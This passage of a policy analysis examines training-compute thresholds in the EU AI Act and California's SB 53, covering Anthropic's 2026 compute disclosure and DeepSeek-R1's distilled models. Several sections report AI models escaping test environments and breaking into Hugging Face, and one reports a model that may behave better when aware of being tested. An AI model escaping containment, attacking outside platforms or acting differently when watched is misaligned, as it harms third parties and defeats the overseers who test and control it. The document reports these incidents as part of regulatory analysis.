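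Making a model smaller does not necessarily take it out of the upper tier. The Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. The law firm DLA Piper, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), reads this to mean that smaller variants of a covered model remain covered. On that reading, a 4-bit version of a systemic-risk model stays in the upper tier when the model's own developer publishes it, even if it fits on a much cheaper machine.

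Distillation is harder to classify. If the smaller model had its own pre-training run, it would seem to be a new model, and the guidelines exclude the larger model's training from the smaller model's total. On that reading, a company could distil a model trained with 10^26 operations into one with 8 billion parameters and face only the lower tier's duties for the smaller model.

### Contesting the presumption

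When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the main way to meet it is to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The upper tier's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

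A provider cannot avoid classification by citing its model's safeguards. The European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. Biden's executive order took the same approach.

The standard for contesting the presumption also changes over time, because it compares a model with "the most advanced models". As the leading models improve, a provider whose model is only slightly above 10^25 will find it easier to show that the model is no longer one of them. An excused model would still be as capable as when it was new, and any danger it posed then would remain.

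Under the Act, a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models belongs in the upper tier even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. But unless the Commission adopts other benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold. A model below the threshold could therefore meet the definition without the provider or the Commission acknowledging it, and in practice it would probably enter the tier only if the Commission put it there.

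### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

The list of criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy that training took) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The provision reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4* allows the Commission to update the criteria itself.

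Legislators did not choose parameter count as the threshold, but it is one of several considerations in designating a model. This is reasonable, because the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya calls for an "overall assessment", which no single number can provide. But a small, efficient model would score low on both parameters and compute, so the case for designating it would have to rest on what it can do or how widely people use it. Wide use is hard to establish for an open-weight model, because its developer can count downloads but not users.

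A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed 10^25 operations and failed to notify it. In that case the duties apply from the date of the crossing, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

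### What open-source models are excused from

Providers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they do not need a representative there either. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect a model whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

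The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires separate permission above a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only through its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. The provider may still sell optional support alongside a free model. A licence may prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate, but the clause does not technically prevent anyone from using a downloaded copy that way.

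The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of an open-weight model above 10^25 operations therefore has the full set of duties, some of which are hard to carry out once the weights are public. The provider is supposed to reduce risks throughout the model's life but mostly has to do so before release, when it can still filter the training data, test how easily the guardrails can be removed or decide not to publish.

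The open-source exemption matters less for safety than the 10^25 threshold. The exemption excuses open-source providers below the threshold from some paperwork, but no provider below it has to assess or reduce systemic risk, whether its model is open or closed.

### The one-third rule for modified models

A person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' numerical criterion is that the modification must take more than a third as much compute as training the original did. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

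Suppose someone fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, ten times as many as in the first section's example. The original training used 15 trillion tokens.

Original training, from the first section: 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

One third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

The fine-tuning uses 1/50,000 of the compute needed to cross the line. A single A100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would finish it in about eleven hours, for a little over $20 at $2 per chip-hour. Crossing the line would take 5 trillion tokens and cost more than $200,000, by the estimate in the previous section.

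The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A modifier who trains the whole model therefore crosses the threshold if the new training text is more than a third as long as the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be 5.2 trillion tokens, almost the same as for the 8-billion-parameter model. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of small and large models alike.

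Modifiers who do not know the original compute and cannot estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other model. The fine-tuning in the example would still be about 7,000 times too small.

Removing a model's refusals takes about as much computation as the example, or less, so it does not make someone a provider under the one-third criterion. The Act's duties for providers also do not apply if that person keeps the modified model on a private machine, because they cover only models supplied to others in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading the model to a public repository, even for free, can count as putting it on the market, but the modification would still be far below the one-third threshold.

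Compute is a poor measure of this kind of change. Fine-tuning that removes a capable model's guardrails could greatly alter its systemic risk, one of the three factors in the underlying test. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could in theory treat the person responsible as a new provider, but it would have to depart from its own published criterion and identify that person. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one-third and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

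The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should anticipate small modifications, including the cheap removal of guardrails, in its own risk assessment. But only providers in the upper tier have to make one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the Act's rules on general-purpose models require neither the developer nor the person who fine-tunes it to consider what the model can do without its guardrails.

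### How many models will cross the line

The Commission's workload depends on the number of models above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, had counted 24 by the end of 2024 and 30 by April 2025. That month, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast a total of between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

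Their method starts with all the computation available for AI and works down to individual models. They estimated that this total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, averaging a historical rate of 6.3 with another researcher's forecast of 3.4 and giving the forecast three times the weight. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

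Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch's records for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of each year's largest fairly consistently took about 90% of the compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that this would continue, let the largest model's share vary between roughly 5% and 50%, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the cumulative number of models above 10^25 operations, with the range that contained 90% of the runs.

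| End of year | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| 2027 | 76 | 117 | 201 |
| 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |

The method also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence because the forecasters fitted it to data from those years. For 2024, it gives a median of 23 models, compared with Epoch's count of 24. This is a somewhat better test, although the forecasters had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

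The number of models the Act covers could be higher or lower than the forecast. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But some of the models counted will never go on sale in the EU. The forecast is based on computation, not ability, so it cannot show how many of the 165 models would be dangerous or how many dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

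Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. By their median estimate, a law covering each new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far would apply to 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. This would keep the regulator's workload steady and fit the Act's phrase "the most advanced models" better than a fixed number does. But it would release developers from their duties as others trained larger models, and it would miss capable models trained with little compute.

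### The argument over updating the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what could require a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computation cheaper.

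Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold and experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to making one. The official text as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. An amending law that took effect that day, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed several of the Act's deadlines and banned "nudification" apps but did not change the threshold.

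Raising the threshold to the American figure of 10^26 would cut the median forecast for the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. It would also free providers of models between the two thresholds from their safety duties, and restore the open-source exemption to those whose licences qualify. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 to include DeepSeek-V3 by compute alone, and that would also bring in many less capable models.

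Additional criteria would avoid some of this trade-off. In its 2024 questions and answers, the Commission mentions extra thresholds as a possibility, and the Act lets it add benchmarks. Its research centre, the JRC (2025), ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out how to categorize models. This work resulted in six reports, including the study by Erben and colleagues.

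### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

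Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act gives a stronger legal presumption of compliance to those who follow official technical standards. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

The Commission's first known step was to request information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that requests had gone to leading developers, more than 30 providers in all. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents.

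Huxiu also points to a gap in the Act's coverage before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development, and one of the summer's incidents involved OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. The guidelines narrow the gap somewhat by calling for risk management to start with pre-training, and by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells. But a model that a company is only testing may still fall outside the Act, however much compute went into it.

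The thresholds also depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. With the permitted error of 30%, a developer could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. Outsiders can verify compute, but this is of little use until a regulator does so. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

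On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a hosted model would end access through the provider's service. Recalling an open-weight model could stop the provider from distributing further copies, but copies already on private computers would keep working.

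## Frontier models trained below the American line in 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. AI companies normally keep such figures secret, so legislators had only outsiders' estimates to rely on when they debated thresholds. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 releases did not meet their definition.

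### What Anthropic disclosed and what it left out

Two of the company's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, made the disclosure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base voluntary limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It mentions the compute figure to support a wider claim that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

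According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

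Anthropic's spending fits that description. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts it at nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Clark's price of $104 million, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 1% of that. Much of the rest presumably goes to running models for customers. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumed that developers would spend 40% of all AI computation in 2026 on training the models they release. For Anthropic, 40% of that quarter's spending would buy about 38 runs of 10^26 operations. The company evidently operates very differently from what the forecast assumed, so the forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 may be too high.

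Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold or give a figure for any of them. The most detailed guess is in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's wording does not rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. He suspects that they did, and that the models below the threshold include several versions of Opus, the next size down. If he is right, the American threshold still covers the strongest Claude models but not the next strongest. He inferred this from prices and published charts, and he revised his earlier estimates downwards after the disclosure.

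The disclosure also covers only models that Anthropic released. As of November, the company was using a stronger one internally. 机器之心 reports that the internal model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Anthropic did not disclose how much compute the internal model took.

Whether the figures include later training matters because SB 53 counts it and because it now adds much of a model's ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet their scores on the same index rose from 130 to 140.5. According to the post that opened the LessWrong discussion, McCandlish clarified on X that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, they are at least roughly comparable with the statutory threshold.

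Anthropic has not explained whether its count of training computation includes the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning, or the computation that larger models used to write training text for smaller ones. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six, by the formulas in the first section. A developer that counted only the training would leave out a quarter of the total, and more if it discarded many attempts before training on the rest. The European guidelines would require Anthropic to count both the attempts and the larger models' computation if the text was not public, but SB 53 has no such detailed rules.

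### One company, two kinds of model

Anthropic is very probably a large frontier developer under SB 53. It earns far more than $500 million a year, and "most" implies that at least one of its 2026 releases exceeded the threshold. But a company's status does not bring all its models under the law. Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains Model A with 2 × 10^26 operations and Model B, in a separate run, with 6 × 10^25. Model A makes the company a large frontier developer, with the following duties for each model.

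| Duty under SB 53 | Model A (2 × 10^26) | Model B (6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Include it in the published safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a report when releasing it | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged only |

The company may choose to treat Model B the same way as Model A. Developers have commercial reasons to test every model they sell, and a company that promises in its framework to do so risks a penalty if it lies about keeping the promise. But the promise is voluntary, and the company could drop Model B from the next version of the framework.

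California's *SB 53* also excludes models below the threshold through its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks arising from a frontier developer's work with a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon.

Whether Model B counts as a frontier model can depend on how the company makes it. If the company fine-tunes Model A, the compute total includes Model A's original training, so Model B is a frontier model whatever its size. If the company trains Model B from scratch on text generated by Model A, only Model B's own training seems to count. A company could therefore keep its largest model for internal use, distil it into several products below the threshold, and never have to publish a release report. It would still have to send the state summaries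 of the risks from using the large model internally. Nesov suspects that one of the Opus models was produced partly by this kind of distillation, though nothing Anthropic has disclosed confirms it.

Anthropic's smaller models scored worse than its larger ones in automated audits of misbehaviour. Kaplan published scores for four models that the company had put through later training at about the same time, with lower scores meaning less misbehaviour. As 机器之心 reports them, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audits also measure how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm it could do, and a more capable model could do more. Even so, the scores don't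 support exempting smaller models on the assumption that they are safer.

Kaplan's prediction raises a larger problem for the law. If a company can reach the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations, a new competitor could build one of the world's most capable models and have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The New York and Illinois laws copy these definitions and so have the same gap.

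### The Hugging Face break-in

A July 2026 incident had already shown how little SB 53 covers. Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called this a mistake. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish argued that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations alone. He also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's models. If those models were trained with fewer than 10^26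 operations, SB 1047 would not have covered them either, because it used the same threshold and added a minimum cost.

The threshold is probably only part of the explanation. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control over a frontier model, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, requires mass casualties or enormous damage. The break-in fits none of these three. The fourth is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Models that escape from testing might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute whether they deceived it and whether its test was of the excluded kind. So a lower threshold would have given California an argument for requiring a report, but not one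 certain to succeed.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin.

### What California's report recommends

Governor Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble refers to AI agents "working, at times independently and at times collectively, to defeat security protocols". In the order, he asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

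The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The report recommends that companies report more kinds of incident and undergo independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment. This would address what went wrong in July more directly than a new compute threshold, since OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face. Companies would also have to develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, although an order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor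 without human input.

The summary proposes that the state set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, such standards would need no compute threshold, and they would address the objection in Newsom's 2024 veto message that a law for the largest models overlooks dangerous small ones. They would also cover university spin-offs and two-person start-ups, which every American law so far has tried to avoid. A legislature that adopts the recommendation will have to decide either how light to make the standards or which companies to exempt.

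Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act in January, the month he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, with the Speaker of the Assembly as co-author and the state's attorney general as a sponsor. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bill published the next day, describes it as a tougher SB 53, with stronger enforcement and a threshold of 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. The bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

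PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) focuses on AB 1's provision to place independent evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models. These evaluators could make the exact threshold less important, because they can notice when a model trained with modest compute is unusually capable, provided that their access is not limited to models above the threshold.

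### The argument over 10^25

Anthropic had also been asking for a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large AI developers since June 2026. McCandlish recalled that when the company supported SB 53 in 2025, it described 10^26 as a starting point. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and he considers that fair. He expects this because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more capable models between the two thresholds.

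A company that asks for regulation may hope it will burden smaller rivals more. Anthropic's motive is harder to judge here because it disclosed information that its competitors keep secret, in support of a rule that would cover more of its own models. But Anthropic can also afford the additional reports much more easily than a small company can, and the belief that it is the most efficient developer is flattering.

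Members of Congress face the same choice of threshold, and the debate includes a draft federal bill and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. A federal law could replace the state thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules and found that they agree on much of what developers should do but differ on what to cover, with American bills often using a high compute threshold.

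David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI policy, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would reach start-ups and is far below the compute used to train the leading models. His point about start-ups is somewhat persuasive if compute is the only test. Clark estimates that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. The forecast of model numbers also supports his point, with about three times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 by the end of 2026.

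A revenue test changes this considerably. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. If legislators lowered only the compute threshold in SB 53, the start-up would become a frontier developer but not a large one, and would have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a short report when it released the model. If the law applied the $500 million revenue test to every duty, the start-up would have none. Anthropic's proposal already covers only large developers, and Mowshowitz writes that AB 1's meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories.

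With such a test, the lower threshold would mostly add models, not companies. Anthropic would have to treat its mid-sized models as it already treats its largest. The threshold would also bring in any high-revenue company that has kept all its models between 10^25 and 10^26, but Sacks is not worried about that kind of business. Many of these companies have to track the 10^25 figure anyway if they sell in the European Union.

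A revenue test exempts rich laboratories that sell little from the heavier duties, or from every duty if the test applies to all of them. It treats these laboratories the same as start-ups with little money, although only the start-ups need protection from paperwork. A test based on total spending on research and computing would separate the two better.

The disclosure weakens Sacks's other point, about the distance from the leading models, though the point still holds for the largest ones. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would be 30 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. But most of the year's Claude releases, including some that were at the frontier when they came out, took fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than ten times the threshold, and some may not have exceeded it at all. Public estimates made the distance look larger because they were typically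 too high.

A first filter can also reasonably sit below the frontier. It has to be set lower than the models it is meant to catch, and how much lower depends on the cost of examining the harmless ones it also catches. A release report and a set of tests cost little for a company with billions in revenue, which probably runs the tests anyway, but they might be a serious expense for a start-up. That possible expense is a reason to have the revenue test, not to keep the threshold at 10^26.

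### How long a lower line would last

A threshold of 10^25 would close the gap between Model A and Model B at once. The difficulty is that the methods that brought frontier models below 10^26 are still improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 15 months of progress:

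log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.29 years

Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models fell below the law's threshold.

Legislation takes up part of that time. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, almost 13 months after the disclosure. By then, at the same rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations in December 2026 with about 1.5 × 10^25, only just above the new threshold. Matching a model that took 3 × 10^25 would need about 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. A bill with an urgency clause could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

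These dates depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which is uncertain. Nesov estimates that the training methods that became available in 2026 reduce the computation needed by only about a factor of three. If it fell that much every year, the lower threshold would last about two years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, which would shorten the period. Developers may also use the efficiency gains to improve their best models, and so keep training them with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold would then still cover the leading models, but it would miss models trained with less computation that match what the leading ones could do a year or two earlier. That gap is acceptable if abilities stop being dangerous once they are no longer new, but help with a biological weapon plainly remains dangerous unless defences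 have improved in the meantime.

So a lower threshold mostly delays the problem, but the delay has some value. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy. With the threshold at 10^26, it generates none about the models Anthropic described, and California learned of the gap from a company that chose to disclose it. With the threshold at 10^25, the state would receive reports on mid-sized models while they are still near the frontier, and could find out how dangerous they are before other developers reproduce them for less. It would learn much less about the most efficient developers, since even DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, falls well below 10^25.

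## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and how fast capabilities move into small models

In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It also released six much smaller models that it had trained to reason the same way. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up less than 1 GB at 4 bits per weight, yet it scored higher on a mathematics competition than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading chatbots of 2024. A training-compute threshold captures almost nothing about how the small models gained this ability.

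### How DeepSeek trained R1

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), begins with an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took V3 as it stood after pre-training and applied reinforcement learning alone. For each question in mathematics, coding, science or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each one against the known solution or ran the code against tests, and training then favoured the answers that beat the average of their group:

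advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

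Nobody showed the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work and tried other approaches. Its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, the American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four steps:

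1. It fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of questions several times each, and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 again on all 800,000.
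4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Training R1-Zero, producing the data and training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours in total, about 5% of what V3 had taken, and cost $294,000. If the chips ran as fast as they did during V3's pre-training, this work used about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. Including V3, the total is roughly 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the European threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of the American one. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models.

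### The six distilled models

For the small models DeepSeek reused the 800,000 samples from the third step. It took six open models that other companies had already trained, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, and fine-tuned each on the samples for two or three passes, without any reinforcement learning. The later version of the paper gives enough detail to work out the compute. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with three passes:

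804,745 samples × 5,355 tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 tokens per pass

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the 7.2 × 10^23 operations used to train the original model. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 1,400 hours, which would cost under $3,000 at $2 an hour.

The table gives DeepSeek's scores, in per cent. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

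| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| o1-mini | Undisclosed | 63.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 336 GB | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled 1.5B (Qwen) | 0.8 GB | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled 7B (Qwen) | 3.5 GB | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
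| Distilled 8B (Llama) | 4 GB | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled 14B (Qwen) | 7 GB | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled 32B (Qwen) | 16 GB | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled 70B (Llama) | 35 GB | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter model beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on all three tests, and it fits on a gaming card when its weights are stored at 4 bits each. GPT-4o scored 0.8 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, so DeepSeek slightly overstates the result when it writes that its model beat GPT-4o "across the board". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without the long reasoning that the small models had learned, and the mathematics scores partly reflect that difference. On GPQA, which depends more on knowing science, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat every distilled model except the largest.

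Some of DeepSeek's scores may also be too high. Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, lists the 14-billion-parameter model at 48% on GPQA, 11 points lower than DeepSeek's figure, although its 62% for the 32-billion-parameter model matches DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without the large one. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and it also scored lower on every other test. The small model therefore learned more by imitating the large one than by trial and error, and with far less computation. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical but that going beyond current abilities may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

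The small models did not go through the step that trained R1 to be harmless. DeepSeek ran that step after collecting the 800,000 samples, about three quarters of which are mathematics and code. Any refusals by the distilled models must come from the original Qwen and Llama models or from the general samples. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* warns that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable, and that further fine-tuning could weaken a public model's protections.

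### What a compute threshold registers

A compute threshold measures the operations used in training, but not improvements in algorithms or training data. Those improvements let DeepSeek-V3 perform about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the compute.

Distillation also adds little to the small models' compute totals, because R1's own training does not count towards them. Under California's rule, the 8-billion-parameter model stays at about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Under the European guidelines, generating the samples could count too, but DeepSeek reports only 5,000 chip-hours for creating the data, which is at most about 6 × 10^21 operations at V3's pre-training speed. Even including that, the distillation used about a thirty-sixth of the compute that would make DeepSeek the provider of a new model under the one-third rule.

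Distillation can also happen without anyone planning it. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add such text deliberately. Regulators would find even deliberate distillation hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check reported compute or whether a developer used distillation to get round a threshold.

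Quantization involves no training, so it does not count toward a training-compute threshold. Without quantization, the 32-billion-parameter model would take up 64 GB and need a data-centre chip instead of a gaming card.

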